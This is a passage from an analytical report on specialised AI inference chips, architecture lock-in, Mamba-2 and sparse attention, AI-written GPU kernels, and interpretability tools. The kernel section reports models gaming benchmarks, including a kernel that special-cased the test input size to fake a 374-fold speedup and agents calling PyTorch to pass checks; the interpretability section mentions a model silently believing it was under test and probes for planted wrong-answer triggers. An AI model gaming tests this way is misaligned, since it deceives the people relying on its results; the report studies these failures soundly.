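Several outside accounts go further and report that the system runs Mamba, a state-space model. *Partnering with Etched*, by Sequoia Capital, an investor in the company, lists Mamba among the architectures that the system excels at running. The trade publication Converge Digest attributes a similar list to Etched, and the research firm Sacra writes that Etched validated the system on production traffic patterns that included Mamba.

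Etched's own pages support only part of this. The June post describes running production traffic patterns through a simulator and names no models. Etched's *From Zero to One* (2026), the post about the first delivery, doesn't mention Mamba either. In a press release the same day, Etched (2026) announced that its clusters were already running "non-transformer designs", but it didn't name one or give a speed. The news site Forkast notes that no independent test has confirmed the claim about state-space models.

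Unless Etched is using the phrase very loosely, the press release means the 2024 claim that its hardware would run only transformers no longer holds. It doesn't show that state-space models run well on the hardware. The change is less surprising than it sounds, because researchers have reworked state-space models into blocks of matrix multiplication, which Etched's chips do best. Shan and colleagues warn that the chips' very large multiplying grids may need big batches or layer widths that divide exactly. Etched describes its grids as "splittable", which might reduce that problem. The hardware may therefore now favour certain matrix shapes more than it favours transformers.

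### Testing the twentyfold claim

Etched attributed Sohu's speed to higher utilisation and more arithmetic on each chip. It put utilisation at over 90% for Sohu and about 30% for a GPU. That accounts for a factor of three, so the extra arithmetic has to supply a factor of about 6.7.

To show that a chip could do more matrix arithmetic without more transistors, Etched estimated the share of an H100's transistors used for it. A multiply-and-add circuit takes about 10,000 transistors, and the H100 has about 270,000 of these circuits, so they use 2.7 billion of its 80 billion transistors, or 3.3%. A chip with the same number of transistors and 6.7 times as many of these circuits would use about 22% of its transistors for them.

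But Etched was wrong to imply that programmability takes up most of the rest. Much of a GPU consists of caches, registers, memory controllers and links to other chips, and a transformer chip needs all of these. Adding multiplying circuits also requires more wiring and storage to supply them with data.

Jalapeño offers a rough check on whether programmability wastes most of a GPU's area. It gave up training and had no old software to support, so its designers could have used the space saved for arithmetic. If programmability were that wasteful, one would expect Jalapeño to have a higher peak than a GPU die of similar size made on the same process. The improved version now in manufacture peaks at 13,400 trillion 4-bit operations per second, while a single Rubin die, which meets those conditions, reaches 17,500 trillion. The comparison is imperfect because Jalapeño remains programmable and OpenAI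 held its power to 700 watts, compared with 900 to 1,150 for the Rubin die. Per watt, Jalapeño's peak is between roughly equal to Rubin's and 26% higher.

Power may be the tighter limit. Etched wrote in June 2026 that AI chips slow their clocks to avoid overheating and often sustain less than half of their peak speed. Its remedy is to run the arithmetic circuits at under half the usual voltage. The energy a circuit uses each time it switches grows with the square of the voltage, so halving the voltage cuts that energy to about a quarter. But circuits switch more slowly at low voltage, so the chip needs more of them. Etched now attributes much of its advantage to this technique, which would speed up any architecture made of matrix multiplications, not only transformers.

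Memory bandwidth also limits performance, by an amount that depends heavily on the workload. In Etched's own example, a chip runs Llama 70B with prompts of 2,048 tokens and answers of 128. At each step, it performs about 304 trillion operations and reads 212 gigabytes of weights and cache. A chip with the memory bandwidth of an H200 could therefore do up to 6,800 trillion operations per second before bandwidth limited it. That is 23 times what an H200 achieves at 30% utilisation, so a twentyfold gain is just possible.

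With prompts shortened to 128 tokens, the same formulas give only about 36 trillion operations per step, but each step still reads 148 gigabytes, mostly weights. Memory would therefore limit any chip with that bandwidth to about 1,200 trillion operations per second, roughly four times the H200's achieved speed. A larger batch would raise the limit, but each user would wait longer. The twentyfold figure could therefore apply at best to long prompts and short answers, and Etched has published no measurement that confirms it.

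### Google's reported Frozen v2

Google may go further than OpenAI and fix parts of one model family's architecture in a chip. The Information's *Google Plans New ‘Frozen’ Chip to Run Its AI Models* reported the plan in July 2026, citing two people with direct knowledge of the project. Google has not confirmed the plan, and a spokesperson said that not every project goes into production.

Engineers on the project expect the chip, informally called Frozen v2, to serve 6 to 10 times as many tokens per unit of power as Google's newest TPUs. Tom's Hardware's *Google reportedly developing 'Frozen v2' chip with Gemini's architecture* gives 2028 as the earliest deployment date and attributes the expected gain to specializing the chip for Gemini, Google's main model family. A TPU has to be ready for any model, so it makes many decisions while it runs. Frozen v2 would have some of those decisions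 built into its transistors, so it would take fewer steps and move less data for each request.

Google could still load new weights, and the chip would stay useful as long as new versions of Gemini kept the same architecture. An earlier proposal, led by Google DeepMind's chief scientist Jeff Dean, would have put the weights in the silicon as well. Google set it aside because a chip tied to one version of a model would go out of date too soon.

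Google reportedly has not decided how much of the architecture to fix in the circuit, and the strength of the lock-in depends on that choice. If the circuit fixed only the order of operations within a layer, Gemini's designers could still add layers or experts. If it also fixed the width of each layer, they couldn't widen the model without a new chip.

The number of chips matters as much as their efficiency. Suppose Frozen v2 uses an eighth of a TPU's energy per token, and a new architecture can run only on TPUs. If Google serves 10% of Gemini's tokens on Frozen chips, the new architecture has to use about 9% less energy than today's Gemini uses on a TPU to match the mixed fleet. If Google serves 90% on Frozen chips, the new architecture has to use about 79% less. Google reportedly plans to make far fewer Frozen chips than TPUs and regards this generation partly as a trial, which suggests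 a share closer to 10%, though a successful trial could lead to one closer to 90%.

The projected advantage may also shrink before 2028. If the baseline is the 2026 TPU, and the next TPU doubles the work done per watt, an advantage of 6 to 10 times falls to 3 to 5 times.

### Taalas's hardwired weights

The Toronto startup Taalas has made the kind of chip that Google set aside. Its HC1, launched in February 2026, holds all the weights of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B in read-only memory written at the factory. According to Futurum Group's *AMD Acquires Taalas to Advance AI Workload Optimization*, Taalas says that a single transistor both stores a 4-bit weight and multiplies by it. The chip doesn't need to fetch weights, so it avoids the main delay in decode and needs no off-chip memory stacks.

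AI Central's *Hardwired* cites Taalas's claim that the HC1 generates text for one user 74 times as fast as an Nvidia H200 and eight or nine times as fast as Cerebras, the previous leader on this model. An H200 would match the HC1's total output if it could serve 74 users at once, each at its single-user speed, and batching closes some or all of that gap. The large speedup therefore benefits only customers who need one very fast stream of text.

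Size is a harder problem because the HC1 holds 8 billion weights and, at 815 square millimetres, is already close to the largest die a factory can print. Zuhair, in *This New AI Chipmaker, Taalas, Hard-Wires AI Models Into Silicon*, reports Taalas's figure of 12,000 tokens per second per user for DeepSeek R1 on 30 chips. DeepSeek R1 would need about 84 chips at the HC1's density, so the 30-chip figure must assume a denser design.

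HotHardware's *AMD Buys Startup Taalas To Bake AI Models Straight Into Silicon* describes the chip as having "zero flexibility". That is nearly right, apart from the text-length setting and the small sets of extra weights that users can load. These weights usually take a form called a low-rank adapter. If a layer computes Wx from its input x, the adapter changes the result to

Wx + B(Ax)

where W stays in the silicon and A and B are thin matrices in rewritable memory. For a W of 4,096 by 4,096 and an adapter with an inner dimension of 16, A and B together hold about 131,000 numbers, or 0.8% as many as W. An adapter can change the model's style or improve it at a particular task. It can't add layers or change how attention works, and it probably can't turn an old model into one as capable as its successors. Whether it could reliably correct a dangerous behaviour is a question for interpretability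 research.

Taalas says it takes about two months to turn a finished model into finished chips, much less than for a conventional design. But Llama 3.1 8B, the model built into its HC1 chip, was already about a year and a half old when the chip appeared.

In August 2026, AMD (2026) agreed to buy Taalas, subject to regulatory approval, and said it would combine the technology with its Instinct GPUs. Jon Peddie Research's *AMD buys Taalas and a very different idea about AI inference* describes one way to do this for a mixture-of-experts model, though it says AMD probably won't choose exactly this split. A programmable chip would handle attention, the KV cache and anything else that changes, and a hardwired chip would hold the experts, whose weights stay the same and make up most of the model. Developers could revise attention without new chips, but they would still need new ones whenever they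 retrained the experts. The combination would therefore reduce lock-in to an architecture more than lock-in to a particular set of weights.

### Gain and flexibility compared

The table ranks the designs by how strongly each ties its owner to existing models, strongest first. The gains are measured against different baselines, so they can't be compared directly.

| Chip | Change that would make it obsolete | Gain and evidence |
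|---|---|---|
| Taalas HC1 | A better model of similar size | 74 times an H200's speed for one user; company figure |
| Google Frozen v2 | A new Gemini architecture | 6 to 10 times the tokens per watt of Google's newest TPUs; engineers' projection |
| Etched Sohu, as announced in 2024 | A successor to the transformer | 20 times an H100's throughput on long prompts; company claim |
| Etched's 2026 systems | Possibly a model without large, regular matrices | No published benchmark |
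| OpenAI Jalapeño | A shift away from matrix multiplication or its number formats | 1.5 to 1.9 times the work per watt of a GB200 or GB300; measured |
| Nvidia Rubin | Little in the near future, though some models run slowly | 5.4 times the work per megawatt of a GB200; Nvidia and CoreWeave figures |

The claimed gains mostly grow as designers fix more of the model in hardware, but the evidence for those gains gets weaker. Rubin is an exception because it improves on the previous generation by about as much as Google's engineers hope to gain by fixing Gemini's architecture, and its buyers give up no flexibility.

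A rough rule shows how much flexibility a given gain can pay for. If two chips cost the same to buy and run, the specialised one does more work over its life when

gain × its useful years > the general chip's useful years

To match the lifetime output of a general chip that stays useful for five years, a specialised chip that is 1.5 times as productive has to last at least three years and four months, while one that is eight times as productive needs to last less than eight months. Jalapeño's measured advantage is therefore too small to justify a design that a new architecture could make useless, which gives OpenAI a commercial reason to keep the chip general. Taalas can sell a chip with a short life only if the chip still has a large advantage when compared with GPUs that serve many users. This calculation leaves out the cost of designing and installing each replacement, which makes short-lived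 chips less attractive.

Ranking the chips by their effect on the whole field would give a different order. An HC1 ties its owner to one small model, but few people will keep using Llama 3.1 8B because such a chip exists. Jalapeño restricts its owner far less, yet OpenAI plans to install it at gigawatt scale and apply what the company learns to two further generations. A slight advantage for certain models across that much hardware could hold back a rival architecture more than a few chips that can run only one model.

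## What a new architecture needs to compete

A new architecture can compete before it has its own chip if its designers can make it run well on chips that companies already own. They need a version that does most of its computation as matrix multiplication. They also need fast kernels, the small programs that carry out each operation on a particular chip, and support in the software that trains and serves large models. Finally, they need results from a large enough model to persuade companies to invest in a larger one. State-space models and their close relatives have achieved all four since 2023.

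### Recasting Mamba's scan as matrix multiplication

Mamba is a state-space model that Albert Gu and Tri Dao published in 2023. At each token t, it updates a state h, which is a list of N numbers, and reads an output from it:

hₜ = Aₜhₜ₋₁ + Bₜxₜ

yₜ = Cₜᵀhₜ

Here xₜ is one of the numbers that represent the token. Aₜ controls how fast old information fades, Bₜ what the model writes into the state, and Cₜ what it reads out. Mamba computes all three from the current token, so it can remember important words and skip others. Earlier state-space models used the same A, B and C for every token, which let them process a whole text as one convolution. Because Mamba's values vary by token, it can't use a convolution and instead uses a scan, which combines the updates in order. Dao and Gu (2024) note in *Transformers are SSMs* that the scan doesn't use a GPU's matrix units, even with careful optimisation.

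Their second version, Mamba-2, starts from what the updates add up to. Substituting each one into the next gives

yₜ = Σ Cₜᵀ(Aₜ ··· Aₛ₊₁)Bₛxₛ, summed over every token s up to t

In Mamba, Aₜ is a diagonal matrix, so each number in the state fades at its own rate. Dao and Gu restricted it to a single number aₜ between 0 and 1, which makes the whole state fade at one rate. The fading then separates from the rest:

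yₜ = Σ (aₜ ··· aₛ₊₁)(Cₜ·Bₛ)xₛ

This is close to attention, with Cₜ as the query, Bₛ as the key and xₛ as the value. It has no softmax, and the fading factor reduces the influence of older tokens. A GPU can compute Cₜ·Bₛ for all pairs of tokens in one matrix multiplication, scale the results by the fading factors, and multiply them by the inputs.

Dao and Gu also made groups of 64 or 128 numbers in each token's vector share the same fading factors, whereas Mamba gave each number its own. This lets the GPU apply one matrix to 64 or 128 columns of input at once.

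The attention-like form has a drawback, since its arithmetic grows with the square of the text's length. Mamba-2 therefore uses it only within short chunks:

1. It computes each chunk's outputs as if the state had been zero at the start of the chunk.
2. It computes the state each chunk would leave behind, again starting from zero.
3. It passes these states from chunk to chunk to find the true state at the start of each one.
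4. It adds the effect of that starting state to the chunk's outputs.

Steps 1, 2 and 4 are mainly matrix multiplications, which the GPU can run on all the chunks in parallel. Only step 3 has to go through the text in order, and with 4,096 tokens in chunks of 64, it processes 64 states instead of 4,096.

Processing the inputs in chunks gives the same outputs as processing them token by token. In a small example, the state is a single number, the fading factor is 0.5, B and C equal 1, and the inputs are 1, 2, 3 and 4. Going token by token, the outputs are 1, 2.5, 4.25 and 6.125. With the inputs split into two chunks of two, each starting from a state of zero, the outputs are 1 and 2.5, then 3 and 5.5. The first chunk leaves a state of 2.5, which fades to 1.25 at the third token and 0.625 at the fourth. Adding these to 3 and 5.5 gives 4.25 and 6.125, the same as going token by token.

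The two parts can be added because the update is linear. Older recurrent networks, such as the LSTM, pass their state through a nonlinear function at every step, so the effect of the old state depends on the new inputs. A program can't compute the two effects separately and add them. Designers would have to change the model itself to use this method, because no kernel can remove that dependence.

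### What the change gained and cost

Dao and Gu's method ran 2 to 8 times as fast as Mamba's optimised scan. It became faster than FlashAttention-2, a widely used attention kernel, at about 2,000 tokens and was six times as fast at 16,000. It could also use a state eight times the size of Mamba's, which can hold more of the text, with little slowdown.

The restriction did little visible harm in tests. A Mamba-2 model with 2.7 billion weights averaged 60.2% on standard language tests, compared with 59.9% for a Mamba model of similar size. On a test of recalling pairs of items from earlier in a text, Mamba-2 did much better than Mamba, even when both had the same state size.

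A complete model gains less than these kernel speeds suggest. About half of a transformer's layers are feed-forward blocks, which GPUs run efficiently. Dao and Gu warn that a Mamba-2 model may therefore train more slowly than a transformer on texts of about 2,000 tokens. *Kronecker Delta Rule for Long Context Linear Attention* (2026) cites several studies in which linear attention processes more text per second than ordinary attention only when texts reach about 8,000 tokens.

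*Mamba-3* (Lahoti, Li and colleagues, 2026), which Dao and Gu co-wrote, is more critical of Mamba-2. It says that Mamba-2 sacrificed some expressive power for training speed, and that its quality suffers when models are compared using equal resources for inference. Mamba-2 also left decode inefficient. According to *ReplaySSM* (2026), each decode step performs about five operations for every number in the state, and must read and write that number. With 16-bit numbers, this comes to 1.25 operations per byte moved. At that ratio, a chip that can perform 1,000 trillion operations per second and move 4 terabytes per second would use 0.5% of its arithmetic speed. Serving more users at once doesn't help, because each user has a separate state.

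Mamba-3 uses some of the arithmetic capacity that sits idle during decoding. Mamba-2 updates its state with the product of two vectors, while one form of Mamba-3 uses the product of two small matrices. That form does up to four times as much arithmetic per decode step in about the same time. With a state of size 64, it predicted text as well as Mamba-2 did with 128, so it had half as much state data to move.

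Mamba-3 lets the state rotate as well as fade. This enabled it to solve artificial tasks that require tracking a changing quantity, on which Mamba-2 did no better than guessing. At 1.5 billion weights, the matrix form of Mamba-3 scored 2.2 percentage points higher on average than a transformer. Fitting an architecture to a chip can thus improve the model, particularly when the designers use arithmetic capacity that would otherwise sit idle.

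### Sparse attention in blocks

Designers have reshaped attention to suit GPUs in a similar way. Sparse attention saves work by comparing each query with only some of the earlier tokens. *Native Sparse Attention* (Yuan, Gao and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek and two universities, explains why many earlier methods reduced arithmetic without saving much time. Some let every attention head choose its own tokens. In a model where 16 heads share one set of keys and values, the chip must then load every token that any of the 16 chose. The chosen tokens are also scattered through memory, and GPUs read scattered data slowly.

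Native Sparse Attention avoids both problems by restricting the choice, and the model trains with these restrictions from the start. Each query draws on three sources:

- summaries of the whole text, with one summary for about every 16 tokens
- 16 blocks of 64 consecutive tokens each, which the model reads in full
- the most recent 512 tokens

The model selects which blocks to read by matching the query against the blocks' summaries. Heads that share keys and values must all use the same blocks.

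For a text of 65,536 tokens, each decode step reads at most

65,536/16 + 16 × 64 + 512 = 5,632

tokens' worth of keys and values, or 11.6 times less than full attention. Yuan and colleagues give 11.6 as the expected speedup in decode, where memory bandwidth sets the pace. For training, they measured speedups on A100 GPUs of up to 9.0 times in the forward pass, which computes the model's outputs, and 6.0 times in the backward pass, which computes the corrections to its weights.

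Sparse attention also scored higher than full attention in a model with 27 billion weights, averaging 0.456 against 0.443 on nine general benchmarks and 0.469 against 0.437 on a set of long-text tasks. Blocks suit chips, and they may also suit language, because neighbouring tokens often receive similar attention scores. But Yuan and colleagues rejected the alternative of grouping keys by similarity, partly because it was hard to write fast kernels for and left some chips with more work than others. They give no results on its quality, so they could have passed over a better method for one that suited the hardware.

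*Native Sparse Attention* (2025) calls selecting tokens in blocks "crucial" for speed on modern GPUs. Later work suggests that this is too strong, and that better software has loosened a constraint that looked like a property of the chip. *Inference Time Context Sparsity* (2026) tested a method that selects individual tokens on an H100 GPU. Including the time needed to choose the tokens, the method matched the speed of full attention when it read half of them and was 4.17 times as fast when it read one in a hundred. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model that compresses every few tokens into one entry and then selects entries individually.

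### Training and serving software

Dao and Gu describe software built around transformers as a major obstacle for new architectures. Large models, for instance, run across many chips, which must stop to exchange results. Mamba-2 computes its state space parameters A, B and C at the start of each block instead of partway through, as the original Mamba does, which halves the number of these stops.

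Serving software also tends to assume that the model keeps a separate cache entry for every token. Speculative decoding relies on this. If the large model rejects the last two of four tokens that the draft model proposed, a transformer server can delete their two entries. A state-space model has already blended those tokens into its state, so the server must restore an earlier copy of the state or recompute it. Sparse attention calls for different changes. *LeanSparse* (2026) serves a version of DeepSeek-V4 by keeping the keys used for selection on the GPU and moving the much larger store of keys and values to select from to the host computer's memory.

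The developer of an unusual model also depends on others to support it. *Kimi K3*, Moonshot AI's July 2026 announcement of a very large model that mostly uses linear attention, says that before releasing the weights, the company was working with inference providers and open-source maintainers to add support for the model. A small research group could find it harder to get this help.

Compilers may reduce the work needed. *Compiler-First State Space Duality and Portable O(1) Autoregressive Caching for Inference* (Santoni and Thapar, 2026) presents a single Mamba-2 program that runs on both a Google TPU and an Nvidia GPU without custom kernels. With one user on the TPU, it reached 64% of the memory bandwidth in decode and 15% utilisation in prefill, which they calculate is as high as the roofline rule allows. Mince and colleagues found in 2023 that many functions failed or ran slowly on TPUs,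 so portability has improved for this model. But Santoni and Thapar attribute the result to four properties of Mamba-2, including an update that splits into chunks and work that consists mostly of matrix products. A model without those properties would still need its own kernels.

### How good AI-written kernels are

AI-written kernels could weaken architecture lock-in without new chips, but early results were hard to trust.

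*KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo et al., 2025) tested language models on 250 tasks. In each task, the model was given working PyTorch code and had to write a faster GPU kernel that produced the same results. The score was the share of kernels that were correct and exceeded a chosen speedup over the original code.

*KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with models available in May 2026 and found that the usual procedure overstated their performance. Kernels from the best model, GPT-5.5, appeared to run 1.43 times as fast as PyTorch on average. Under stricter rules, they ran 0.88 times as fast, which is slower than PyTorch. Much of the difference arose because the usual comparison left the GPU's matrix units switched off for PyTorch.

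Some of the kernels were also wrong. The standard test used only inputs between 0 and 1. One task was ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel that checked for the size of the test input and returned the input unchanged, which passed the test with a 374-fold speedup. In a real model, the kernel would have failed to replace negative numbers with zero. Zhang and colleagues caught such shortcuts by also testing larger, smaller and negative inputs, and found that they affected 11.6% of the problems.

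The models in that study had no chance to measure and revise their kernels. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Production-Ready?*, gave AI agents that chance on tasks from Alibaba's production servers. The best of six agents reached 10.7% of the speed limit given by the roofline rule, and none matched the kernels already in use. Some agents passed the correctness tests by calling PyTorch's existing functions. Qwen3.7-Max, for example, passed 84.8% of the tests but wrote only 43.8% of its solutions in the required kernel language.

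Yang and colleagues then built a specialised agent with a library of 542 reference kernels and notes on optimisation. With a strong model, it raised performance from 28% to 42% of the limit in a small case study, and it beat the hand-tuned production kernels for both attention operations tested. The agents seem to have mainly lacked specialised knowledge, which is easier to supply than programming ability.

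By October 2026, the best model could beat the experts without such a library. In *D2K-Bench*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave five models 26 tasks on Nvidia's B200 GPU, with up to 350 rounds of writing, testing and revising for each. They ran every task with and without written advice drawn from the expert's design. The table shows average speed relative to the expert kernels for the three models that solved every task correctly.

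| Model | Without advice | With advice |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.15 | 1.43 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.56 | 0.86 |

The other two models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, solved 22 and 21 of the 26 tasks without advice.

A new architecture has no expert-written kernels yet, so plain PyTorch code is a better baseline for it. In this benchmark, the expert kernels ran about 42 times as fast as the plain code, and GPT-6 Astra's unaided kernels ran about 48 times as fast. Most operations would gain less, since Li and colleagues picked tasks where a clever design saves a lot of work. The expert kernels also came from public code in systems such as vLLM and FlashAttention, so the models may have seen some of them in training, which would not be possible for a truly new operation.

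GPT-6 Astra benefited most from advice about the overall algorithm. One task, for example, updates a 4,096 by 11,008 matrix five times in succession. The expert's design combines the updates using 4,096 by 4,096 matrices and changes the large matrix only twice. Dao and Gu's chunks are a similar kind of reformulation. A new architecture may depend on someone finding one, and the strongest model tested evidently still missed some.

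### AI-written kernels in use

AI-written kernels are already in use outside benchmarks. In 2025, Google DeepMind reported that its AlphaEvolve system had sped up a matrix-multiplication kernel used in training Gemini by 23%, which shortened Gemini's training time by 1%.

OpenAI's Jalapeño chip is a more relevant case for lock-in, because a new chip has no existing kernels to reuse. OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to get the three open-weight models that weren't in the original plan running fast within two months. The AI-written versions of selected attention and mixture-of-experts blocks in one of these models, GPT-OSS, ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as versions written by human experts.

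The whole model speeds up less than the selected blocks. If the blocks took 60% of the running time and became 1.8 times as fast, the model would run 1.36 times as fast:

1 / (0.4 + 0.6/1.8) ≈ 1.36

To check correctness, Shan and colleagues confirmed that the models' scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, were about as good as on Nvidia's chips. This test would expose a badly broken kernel but could miss one that fails only on rare inputs.

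The two-month figure may not carry over to other chips or architectures. OpenAI designed Jalapeño to be a predictable target for AI programmers, with explicit control over where data sits and when cores wait for each other. All three models are mixture-of-experts transformers, so the agent wrote new kernels for familiar operations.

Easier kernel development will also help the incumbent architecture, and large companies have more reason to optimize it. In Yang and colleagues' data, the main attention operation accounted for 36.1% of the weighted GPU time and the update step of one form of linear attention for 3.2%. Making attention 1% faster would therefore save Alibaba as much time as making that update about 11% faster. An architecture that nobody uses yet accounts for none of that time, but its inventors don't need Alibaba's help if they can run an agent themselves. Going from plain code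 to a good kernel would also speed up their architecture far more than further tuning would speed up attention.

### Architectures in use in 2026

The open-weight models released in 2026 differ mainly in how they carry information between tokens. Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3.5* combines linear attention with a mixture of experts, and the Qwen team's model card gives the exact layout. The model card for Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* describes a similar combination on a larger scale.

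| Model | How it carries information between tokens | Weights in total and used per token |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 45 linear-attention layers and 15 full-attention layers | 397 billion and 17 billion |
| Kimi K3 | 69 linear-attention layers and 24 full-attention layers | 2.8 trillion and 104 billion |
| DeepSeek-V4 | Sparse attention over a compressed cache, alternating with more heavily compressed attention | 1.6 trillion in total for the largest version |

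All three use mixtures of experts in their feed-forward blocks. *Empowering Hybrid Attention Models on NPUs* (2026) lists GLM-5.3-Flash as another linear-attention hybrid and finds such designs increasingly common among leading open-weight models. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* placed Kimi K3 just behind GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 on many benchmarks in July 2026. A model with full attention in only about a quarter of its layers can therefore come close to the best closed models.

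Dao and Gu's early experiments suggest why companies chose hybrids over pure state-space or linear-attention models. They trained versions of a 48-layer model with 350 million weights and compared their perplexity, a measure of prediction error (lower is better). The pure Mamba-2 model scored 8.60 and a transformer 8.68, but a Mamba-2 model with six attention layers scored 8.26. Dao and Gu suspect that the attention layers look up exact details from earlier in the text, so the other layers don't have to compress everything into their state. Hybrids are also less risky, since a company can replace most of its attention layers without relying entirely on the new kind.

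Dense transformers, which use all their weights for every token, remain common among smaller models. The startup Inception has offered a text diffusion model, Mercury, since 2025, but its underlying network is also a transformer. Diffusion therefore changes the order in which a model writes its answer much more than it changes the operations the chip performs.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google disclose little about their model designs, so outsiders can't say with confidence what architectures the leading closed models use. These models could be ordinary mixture-of-experts transformers or hybrids like Kimi K3. Google's reported plan to build part of Gemini's architecture into a chip for 2028 suggests that the company expects some of that design to last.

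Data on actual use are also scarce. Yang and colleagues' figures come from about 20 models running on more than 10,000 accelerators at Alibaba. Two attention operations took about 40% of the weighted GPU time, more than twelve times as much as the linear-attention update. GPU time understates how many layers use linear attention, since those layers take less time on long texts, but full attention clearly accounts for much more of the work in this fleet.

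Architectures have become more varied. Hugging Face's *Qwen3.5*, an article comparing the open-weight releases of early 2026, is subtitled "Nobody Agrees on Attention Anymore". *Kwai Summary Attention V2 Technical Report* (2026) lists many ways to build a hybrid model. Some hybrids place state-space layers between attention layers, some run both side by side within a layer, and one reuses a single attention module at several depths.

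Almost all of these variations still rely on matrix multiplication. Qwen3.5's linear attention uses it to process text in chunks, as Mamba-2 does. Sparse attention gathers selected keys and values and then multiplies matrices, and each expert in a mixture of experts is a set of matrices. None of the three models in the table depends on the repeated routing that slowed capsule networks or on a recurrence that applies a nonlinear function at every step.

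Lock-in to full attention has turned out to be fairly weak. Less than two years after Mamba-2 appeared, Alibaba released a large model with linear attention in three-quarters of its layers, and it didn't need a new kind of chip to do so. Lock-in to matrix multiplication could be much stronger, but we can't tell from these releases, because a design that was hard to convert into matrix products would probably have been abandoned long before anyone trained it at this scale.

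## Effects on interpretability research

Interpretability researchers try to work out what a neural network is doing from its internal numbers. They mostly study activations, the values a model computes between its input and its answer. In most language models, each layer reads from and adds to the residual stream, a list of running totals kept for each token.

Researchers use several tools on these numbers. A probe is a small classifier, often just a weighted sum, used to detect signs of something like deception in the activations. A steering vector is a list of numbers that researchers add to the residual stream to make a behaviour more or less likely. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that breaks activations into a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers hope that people can recognise what each feature stands for.

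Lock-in could help interpretability research by keeping the models under study similar for years. It could also hinder the research by making more interpretable models too expensive to run.

### The stable-target argument

A commenter on the LessWrong post *ai safety endgame stories* argues for lock-in by imagining that companies build standard parts of AI systems, such as a module for vision or spatial reasoning, into custom chips. A competitor would have to spend far more to train its own versions or develop its own chip, so most companies would use the standard parts. Those parts would change slowly enough for researchers to test them thoroughly, which the commenter thinks is very hard when companies may retrain the whole model regularly.

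Researchers would still have to check the network that joins the parts, because it might learn its own hidden replacement for one of them. The commenter suggests comparing its size with that of the part it might replace. If the joining network has no more weights than the best vision module, it is unlikely to contain a second vision system. If it has a hundred times as many and researchers can't interpret a tenth of them, it has ample room for one. The commenter concedes that keeping the joining network small is the weakest part of the plan.

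Companies mostly train each large model as a whole instead. The closest suggestion to the proposal is that AMD could put a mixture-of-experts model's experts on a hardwired chip and its attention on a programmable one. That would freeze most of the weights, but an expert isn't a module with a known function such as vision.

A weaker version of the argument, which does not depend on modules, is that researchers can keep using their existing tools and knowledge if every new model has the same architecture. How much they could reuse depends on what stays fixed.

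| What researchers have built | New weights, same architecture | New architecture |
|---|---|---|
| Software for a method | Still works | Works if the new model has the parts the method uses |
| Trained probes, steering vectors and autoencoders | Need retraining | Need retraining and sometimes redesign |
| Labels for individual features | Mostly need redoing | Need redoing |
| General findings about how models work | Good starting hypotheses | Weaker starting hypotheses |

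Architecture lock-in therefore mainly preserves software and general findings, rather than trained tools, which are tied to one model's weights. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme case. One language model turns an activation into a written description, a second turns the description back into an activation, and training rewards the pair for recovering the original. Both start as copies of the model under study, so each new model needs a new pair. Anthropic used the method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so.

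Rebuilding tools can take a lot of compute. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), training cross-layer transcoders, which imitate a model's feed-forward blocks using sparse features, can take thousands of GPU-hours for a model with 9 billion weights. Researchers also have to check the rebuilt tools, because a steering vector that no longer works produces no error message. A company that releases a new model every few months has to repeat this work each time, even if the architecture never changes.

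Some methods take less work to transfer to a new model. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) used a model's own neurons as detectors, which requires no extra training. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. If such methods improve, researchers will lose less work when models change. But this method still depends on the architecture, because it needs feed-forward neurons that each add a fixed vector to the residual stream.

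### Tests on other architectures

The stable-target argument would be strong if a new architecture made existing methods useless. In *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) tested whether this happens by applying three methods developed for transformers to Mamba and RWKV, which carry information forward in a fixed-size state.

To compute a steering vector, they averaged a layer's activations over answers that showed a behaviour and subtracted the average over answers that didn't:

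v = mean(h, behaviour present) − mean(h, behaviour absent)

They then steered each model by adding a multiple of v to its residual stream while it ran. Steering changed the probability of a behaviour by at most about 0.15 in a Mamba model with 2.8 billion weights and about 0.2 in a similar transformer. It had little effect on sycophancy (flattery and undue agreement) in either model.

The tuned lens, which predicts the next token from each layer's activations, also worked. As in transformers, the predictions improved steadily from layer to layer.

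For the last test, Paulo and colleagues trained models to answer wrongly whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. They trained probes only on easy prompts without "Bob", where the models answered correctly. The better probes could still identify the right answer in hard "Bob" prompts, scoring above 0.7 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

These methods transferred because they act on the residual stream, which Mamba and RWKV also have. The tuned lens, for instance, requires only that each layer add its output to a running total. Methods that trace attention to earlier tokens cannot be applied to layers without attention.

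Researchers needed a new tool to read the recurrent state itself. In the linear-attention layers of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models, each token updates the state by adding a matrix formed by multiplying a key vector by a value vector. Ordinary sparse autoencoders produce vectors, which can't replace that matrix. *WriteSAE* (Young, 2026) introduced an autoencoder whose features are matrices of the right form. To test it, Young replaced one of the model's own updates with a learned feature and let the model continue. At 92.4% of the positions tested in a Qwen3.5 model with 0.8 billion weights, this distorted the final prediction less than deleting the update did.

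Beating deletion is a fairly easy standard to meet. In the three layers tested, the learned feature's median distortion was 37% to 73% of that from deletion. The test also worked on a small Mamba-2 model, with a success rate of 88.1%, but the same recipe did no better than chance on a Qwen3.5 model with 4 billion weights. Recurrent layers are already widely used in some large models, and the tools for studying them are well behind. In Alibaba's largest Qwen3.5 model, three-quarters of the layers use linear attention.

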